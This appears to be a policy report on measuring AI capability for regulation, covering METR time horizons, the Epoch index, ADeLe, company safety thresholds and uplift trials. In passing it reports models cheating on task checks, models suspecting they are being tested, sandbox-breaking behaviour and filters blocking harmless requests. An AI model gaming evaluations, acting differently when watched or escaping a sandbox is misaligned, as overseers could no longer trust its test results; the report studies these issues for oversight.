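Some companies also want a capability test, but as an optional alternative to a compute threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, calls capability evaluations the best measure and compute an imperfect stand-in. It accepts compute for now because benchmarks saturate, change often and lack common standards, so relying on them alone would leave companies with legal uncertainty. It asks for the compute threshold to be 10^26 FLOP.

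The paper also proposed loosening a rule in the draft Code of Practice for modified versions of a model in the systemic-risk class. Under the draft, a company could skip repeating the safety work if, among other conditions, the new version scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability. The paper proposed requiring this in only a majority of the relevant categories, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, autonomy with tools, and advanced software engineering. A version that improved only in the last two, which are the closest to hacking, would meet this condition. The draft's other conditions, such as a ban on modifications that could be expected to raise general capabilities, would then have to rule out the exemption.

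An optional test would mostly help providers get models out of the class, which they can already attempt by contesting the presumption. Meta would choose the test for Llama 3.1 405B, which is over the compute threshold but scores below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 is under the compute threshold, so DeepSeek would have no reason to choose the test and the model would stay outside the class.

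## METR's time horizon and other candidate units of capability

On the benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU, DeepSeek-V3 gets 1.83 and GPT-4o gets 0.99. These numbers mean little without the results of the other 31 models. A bulb's lumen rating, by contrast, measures light as people see it and doesn't depend on what other bulbs are on sale. AI has no agreed unit like that. The closest candidate, METR's time horizon, expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index and ADeLe instead build general scales from benchmark results.

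### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended, though it is often mistaken for that.

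METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each solution. METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The model then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed the check by cheating.

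Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives a probability of success p for every task length:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂ is the number of times the task length must double to reach the horizon. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

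Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of six task lengths. The best-fitting curve has a slope of 0.57 and a horizon of 2 hours.

| Task length | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 75% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 65% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 25% | 24% |

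If a model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, and its log-odds of success rise by 0.57 each time task length halves, we can calculate its 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.57 gives about 2.4 halvings, which shortens the horizon from 2 hours to about 22 minutes.

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success, but some users need other rates. An office that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate far above 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A hacker who can try again after each failure may be content with 5%.

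A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every 2-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Running out of hard tasks

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the longest 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. By the end of that year it was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's David Rein, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote,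 "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the model fails, and METR's set had few of them. According to Cotra, the set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times for many of those long tasks were also estimated rather than measured.

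When few tasks are informative, one more or one fewer success can change the estimated horizon by several hours. Suppose the invented model's successor has the same slope, and the only informative results are from 20 eight-hour tasks. If it solves 13 of them, its estimated horizon is about 17 hours. If it solves 12, the estimate is about 13 hours, and if it solves 14, about 22 hours.

METR enlarged its test set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and warned in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models could already do nearly all of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger set "now nearly saturated". In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Since May, when METR added an early version of Claude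 Mythos Preview, its time horizon page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On the enlarged task set, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best model's horizon would grow from 12 hours to 16 in less than eight weeks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Longer tasks extend the scale,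 but people have to spend days or weeks on each one to time it, and tasks without a checkable answer also need human judges.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

METR measures its time horizons in hours of human work, so they depend on the people it hired. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that these people were a very small and biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this could matter. If everyone METR timed was systematically faster or slower than a typical expert, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 2-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

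The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, since a uniform error in human completion times shifts all models equally. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what an individual model can do, and a label or threshold needs evidence about individual models.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

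METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR compares its 2-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, because someone who knows a project well would be quicker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers wanted done. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. By that measure, the 50% horizon was around 2 or 3 hours, eight months after METR had put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. The two sets of tasks differ too much to settle that, because OpenAI's researchers chose which jobs to hand over and METR chose tasks with a clear right answer. But the gap is large enough that buyers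 should not take a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can do 12 hours of office work.

METR has also tried measuring the human time a model saves. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster, randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This measure is closer to what an employer wants to know, but the study compares two models on one task, and each measurement takes many hours of skilled people's time.

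### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is the general scale on which Ho and colleagues placed 179 models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the test-takers are models, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

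If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.5, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 82%. Models at 5 and 6 would score 98.9% and 99.8%, so the same one-unit difference in capability that adds 32 points in the middle of the test adds less than one point at the top. The benchmark is saturated at that level, and separating those two models in the index requires results from harder benchmarks.

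A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The researchers had only about a fifth of the possible scores, but they can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. They can also add new benchmarks to the index without running them on every old model. The principal component score proposed for the EU, by contrast, needs every result.

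A unit on this scale has no meaning of its own, however. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the formula's scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Anders Celsius could also choose any zero and any size of degree, but he tied them to the freezing and boiling points of water, which stay fixed. An index of AI models can only be tied to models and benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, which is promoting a rival scale, calls the index unstable because its estimates depend on a set of models and benchmarks that changes every few months.

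The index is nonetheless useful for ranking. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, compared it with METR's chart and found that progress on both became about twice as fast in early 2024, although METR tests mostly programming and the index covers much more. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

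A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None of them, including the two top-ranked models, met the standard expected of an employee.

### ADeLe: a profile of abilities

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in Nature in 2026, rates tasks before it rates models. They defined 18 abilities, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a rubric describing what a task demands at each level. A chemistry question might demand a high level of scientific knowledge, some arithmetic, and no understanding of other people's feelings.

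The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand to produce a profile of that model. The profile might show that the model rarely fails on scientific knowledge but often fails once a task requires close attention to detail. Because the levels come from written rubrics, releasing a new model doesn't change the profiles of older ones. In that respect, ADeLe is more like the lumen than the Epoch index is.

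The profile also predicts results on tasks the model hasn't tried. The ADeLe Team tested this with 15 models, giving the method pairs of problems in which the model had solved one and failed the other. The method correctly identified the solved problem 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, even when the problems came from unfamiliar kinds of task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

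Rating the tasks also exposes weak benchmarks. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities that the designers meant to test with those that the questions actually tested, and calculated the share that appeared in both sets. The highest share was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. MMLU-Pro, the test that would come first in the EU proposal, scored 17%.

*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using ADeLe to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. The Commission now decides this mainly by compute and type of output. The framework measures a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the results into a single measure of generality.

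A measure that combines four areas would deal sensibly with a model that only transcribes speech, because the model could do almost nothing in the reasoning tests. ESM3, the protein model, would be harder to assess, because a test written in English might miss the range of what it can do. Combining the areas also raises again the problem of how to weight them, since a very strong result in one could hide a near-total failure in another.

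The method also needs updating. The first version dates from March 2025, and the strongest model in the published results is OpenAI's o1. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help write newer versions.

### When a number is a unit

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west" of results that nobody can properly compare. Perrier starts from the representational theory of measurement, which treats measurement as mapping relations between things onto relations between numbers. For example, longer rods get bigger numbers, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Anyone who wants to measure capability has to show that the relation "at least as capable as" has the properties such a mapping requires.

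A single capability score always depends on a decision about how much each skill counts. Kimi K3 is strong on science questions but weak at hacking, so whether it is at least as capable as the best American models or clearly less capable depends on how much weight hacking gets. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to customers, so an average of the two rates would misrepresent their performance on both jobs.

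Statistical methods can't find the right list of abilities on their own, because they only detect differences between the models they are given. If every model in a group can write grammatical English, that ability explains none of the differences in their scores, so the analysis misses it. The analysis also misses any ability that all the models lack. The ADeLe Team notes that earlier studies of language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests. When experts define the abilities in advance, they choose the list openly, and other experts can dispute it.

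Even if researchers agree on one ability to measure, they may be able to say only which of two models is better. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares AI scales with degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Nobody has shown that one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of task length, is always the same amount of extra ability. Lewis accepts that higher scores usually identify the better model. But METR's estimate of "1.9 times as fast" for Anthropic assumes equal steps, and METR's data can't test that assumption.

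The objection that a scale's steps are unequal is less serious for regulation, because a threshold only needs to put models in the right order near one point. A minimum age, for example, works well even though a year of growth means different things at 5 and at 17. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level depend much more on equal steps.

Tools and token budgets cause more practical trouble. Just as a bulb's lumens assume a stated voltage, METR's figure assumes a particular setup. METR has to connect each model to software that lets it use a computer, choose among several such programs, and set limits on tokens and time. Epoch's index depends on the conditions behind the benchmark scores it uses, and an ADeLe profile depends on those of its test runs. None of the three could become an official measure until someone fixed these conditions. McFadyen and colleagues' results changed so much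 with the budget that the official figure would need at least two settings, one for ordinary use and one for a determined and well-funded user.

### Thresholds and labels

Of the three, the time horizon is the easiest for a buyer to understand but also the easiest to misunderstand. A law could use it only for thresholds well below the top of the scale. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 would have been clearly above a threshold of 4 hours. A threshold of 8 hours would have fallen within its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Anthropic could reasonably have disputed the result. An evaluation takes METR one to two weeks, which is short enough to do before release if the developer gives access. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days, used five demanding tasks, and said it was not checking the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

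The Epoch index suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities better than its critics suggest, because the definition is relative and a scale that moves with the models is no great drawback. The Commission could, for example, presume systemic risk for any model that scores within a set distance of the leading one. The index would be a poor basis for a fixed danger level, because the meaning of a given value can change when the index is updated. Shoppers would also learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a ranking.

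A full ADeLe profile is too long for a shop label. A consumer label could instead follow the Lighting Facts panel on light bulbs and show only the three or four abilities that matter for a product, such as attention to detail for a bookkeeping assistant. In law, the profile is best suited to deciding which further tests a model needs. It can't replace those tests, because breaking into a network, for example, isn't one of the 18 abilities it covers.

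No government appears to have adopted any of the three as a legal threshold or a consumer label. The closest any has come to official use is as evidence in the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. The report cites the growth in task length, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart one of the report's key references. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published its own capability scales in June 2025. Experts assign the levels by judgement instead of calculating them from test results. The ADeLe Team considers this method less robust but accepts that it is simpler for policymakers.

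Existing plans for consumer labels concentrate on trust and safety. In July 2024 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced guidelines under which makers of generative AI apps would tell users what data they use, how they tested the product, and what risks and limitations remain. She compared this information to the leaflet in a box of medicine. In 2022 the German engineering association VDE and its partners borrowed the A to G grades of the EU's energy label, but they grade qualities such as transparency, privacy, fairness and reliability. A weak chatbot could earn top marks on such a label if its maker documented it well and handled data carefully.

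The EU's AI Act comes closer to an output label for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the measure used to calculate it. The maker can choose a measure that fits the system's one job.

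## Dangerous-capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers separately assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, which general capability scales don't show. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that names a few dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will add once a model reaches it. A model such as Kimi K3, which is much better at science questions than at hacking, could rank near the top of a general scale and be below a hacking threshold.

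### One danger, three wordings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need.

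OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, even if it has no plans for a release. OpenAI introduced this version in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article critical of the change, quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice would have had anyway, which OpenAI judges against the tools available in 2021.

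Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind thresholds could all be summarised as "helps a novice make a weapon", but a model could reach one without reaching another. OpenAI's wording requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's also includes using it. DeepMind's wording includes expected harm, which depends on how many people would try as well as what the model can do.

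The fixed comparison year also matters. If evaluators compared each new model with whatever was online that month, including last year's models, every model would seem to add little. Novices' abilities could then increase greatly over several models without any one model reaching the threshold.

### From a phrase to a decision

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would "significantly help" an attacker, because that would mean giving it to would-be attackers and measuring the harm they caused. Instead, they describe the whole path from idea to attack and look for the steps that stop most people. They then write automated tests for those steps, such as virology questions or long planning tasks with a marking scheme.

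In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers works on a task with the model, another group has only the internet, and graders compare their work. Someone then has to weigh the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

All these tests are proxies. Someone who writes a good plan may still fail in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical skill. But a model that does badly on exam questions may be very useful to a person who knows what to ask.

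### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic got an unclear result from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points.

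The ratio of the two scores is 2.5, but if the true averages lie anywhere within those margins, it could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). A ratio of 1.3 would be a modest convenience, while 6.3 would seriously change what amateurs can do.

In 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests to pass with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could release a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or if stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, were in place. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough away, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included filters that screen conversations as they happen and stronger protection against theft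 of the weights.

This approach accepts false positives, which cost money and block some legitimate biologists, to avoid false negatives, which could lead to deaths. That tradeoff seems right for this danger.

OpenAI reached a similar position on hacking in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agent work, including during training.

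A label that means "not ruled out" becomes less informative as models improve, because capabilities get harder to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a different threshold, for models that could automate AI research, but it found such judgements increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and two thresholds

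Developers publish a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for biology and chemistry.

| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers more than 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Human experts averaged 0.221 |
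| A genetic design test | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 would be of "low concern" |
| Help to biology experts, rated 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 4 matches a world-leading expert |
| Help to chemistry experts, same scale | Two experts compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 | 4 matches a world-leading expert |

The model scores well above Anthropic's reference points on the first two tests. Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident that the model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, and "conservatively" treats it as having done so. This decision has few consequences, because the CB-1 safeguards have been in place since Opus 4. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards exist. That is reasonable for the company, but it would not give a regulator a firm answer about which models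 on the market have the capability.

The CB-2 threshold was harder to assess. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, gave five teams 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished the task without the model.

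That result suggests a model close to replacing scarce experts, as CB-2 describes. But no expert gave Mythos 5.1 the top rating, and the model rarely produced new ideas. It was too optimistic about its plans until someone challenged it, and some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. People who already knew the subject were more likely to catch these mistakes. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach CB-2, but still gave it the wider biological safeguards it had already chosen for Mythos 5.

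Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't show what result would have changed it. Anthropic set reference points for the CB-1 tests in advance, but it didn't say what score would count as crossing the CB-2 threshold on the ratings and the team exercise, on which that decision mostly depends. Three months earlier, it had called the same judgement for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, so it may have few releases left in which to settle the question.

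### Weak elicitation and small trials

A model may score low because its evaluators did not draw out its full ability. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

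Safety training also lowers scores, because a model that refuses a question gets no marks for it. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, and the model tested was earlier than the one on sale.

On one biological design task, Anthropic limited the model to a million tokens. Judging by McFadyen and colleagues' results, a limit of this size could hide some of the model's ability, though nobody has shown that it did.

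Human trials avoid some of these problems but are usually too small. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who succeed at a task from 10% to 20%. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, can estimate how many people they need in each group:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

That is about 400 people, or 800 working days if each works for two days. Graded scores need fewer participants than pass-or-fail results, which is why Anthropic could learn something from groups of eight to ten. But a score for a written plan measures the danger less directly than success at the task itself. With five teams, as in the crop exercise, one unusually good biologist can change the result.

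Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

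Safety margins are one way to handle this uncertainty. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could be scaled up considerably without reaching the danger level before the next round of tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict capabilities accurately enough to set it. DeepMind instead sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, which requires no forecast, though someone must still decide how far below to set it.

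These capability-based policies also used compute. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full reassessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic thus used compute to help decide when to test, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators do.

### One model, two products

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

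| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and weights | Same | Same |
| Price per million tokens | $8 in, $40 out | Same |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Mainly organisations that Anthropic has vetted |
| High-risk hacking requests | Blocked, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead | Looser limits |
| Most biology research requests | Blocked, and Claude Opus 5 answers instead | Looser limits |
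| What a thief could do with the weights | Same | Same |

A compute threshold and a capability threshold that does not account for safeguards would both put Fable and Mythos in the same category. Selling them carries different risks, because a member of the public with a credit card can buy Fable, while organisations have to apply for direct access to Mythos.

This suggests using two labels. A capability label, attached to the weights, should determine how well the company guards them, how it monitors its own staff's use of the model, and what it tells regulators. A risk label, attached to the product, should determine who may buy it. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the first label describes the model and the second describes the system. Anthropic already tests the two separately, using Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users will experience.

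A product's risk label would need more frequent checks than the model's capability label, because a company can change its filters at any time. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the removed blocks had stopped harmless requests, but an outsider can't confirm that from the percentage alone. Some products also offer intermediate access. For example, customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations, can use Mythos 5.2 to scan code for flaws without passing the vetting for direct access.

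The two-label approach works only if the developer keeps control of the weights. For an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two labels become the same because users can run it without the developer's filters.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives company thresholds a place in European regulation. It asks signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable with the safeguards it plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

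The Code goes further towards capability labels than the AI Act does. But compute still largely determines which models come under scrutiny, and each company writes its own tiers, so two signatories can set a tier for the same danger at different levels.

Even when a tier can be measured, companies have room for judgement in deciding whether a model has reached it. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in Europe and California, which includes a second tier for harmful manipulation. In a test of how well models can run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with this tier. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and measures how well a model persuades simulated people.

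Both reasons are good, but using simulated people would have been just as much of a problem if the score had been low. A company that would accept a low score as reassuring should not disregard a high one. Companies should decide before the test which results would count, and the Commission could ask for that when it reviews a framework.

### Who sets the threshold and who can move it

Critics object that companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause development and release if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends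 for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic changed the thresholds too. It clarified the one for automated AI research in April and revised it in July. It revised CB-2 on 26 May, shortly before the June release for which it found the CB-2 judgement much less clear. The company says the new wording matches the danger better, and the timing doesn't show another motive. But outsiders can't rule one out, because the company is revising thresholds that apply to its own models.

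The AI research threshold shows how much wording can matter. One of its two conditions is that progress runs at double the normal rate for reasons plausibly connected with AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. "Double" then means two such years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

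METR estimates the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models at just under double, with an interval that includes 2. That estimate would make it difficult for Anthropic to satisfy the 2025 rule, which required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the 2026 wording, a model reaches the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. The July revision also excluded cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down enough that overall progress stays steady.

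Anthropic's main reply is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. OpenAI similarly reserves the freedom to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The competition argument is a serious one about how a company should respond to a dangerous model, but it has no bearing on how to measure the danger, since a model's ability to help a novice doesn't depend on what competitors do. A company could leave its thresholds alone and openly change its response. The 2026 policy goes some way towards this by putting the thresholds, the company's plans and its recommendations in separate columns.

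Companies also reply that fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic says its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance, and detailed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. In return, it publishes every change to the policy, issues a risk report every three to six months, and shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees.

Outside checks are weaker. Under the policy, an external review is compulsory only if a risk report has important redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the AI research threshold, so the requirement depends partly on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's on AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment of its judgement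 on biology. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, without testing the models. Anthropic agrees that self-assessment is a poor long-term arrangement, and its policy says third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

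The frameworks are least comparable on hacking. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for it, and placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for weapons, AI systems that sabotage their owners, and automated research, but none for hacking, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability and restricts access to Mythos because of Mythos's ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a company test, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. This compares two Anthropic models, but an official would have to run a separate test to find out whether Mythos 5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

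## The classified cyber benchmark of US Executive Order 14409

AI companies define their hacking thresholds differently or have none, so only a common test could show which models exceed the same threshold. President Trump ordered a classified test of this kind on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order created the first US federal category of AI models defined by a capability, whereas Biden's 2023 order and the draft Great American AI Act rely on training compute.

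### Why hacking came first

Hacking was the first capability addressed because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone can fix them. Anthropic gave a preview to 150 organisations in cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws. In a May letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked the White House's National Cyber Director for a plan to handle the surge in discovered flaws and give trusted defenders more access to the models.

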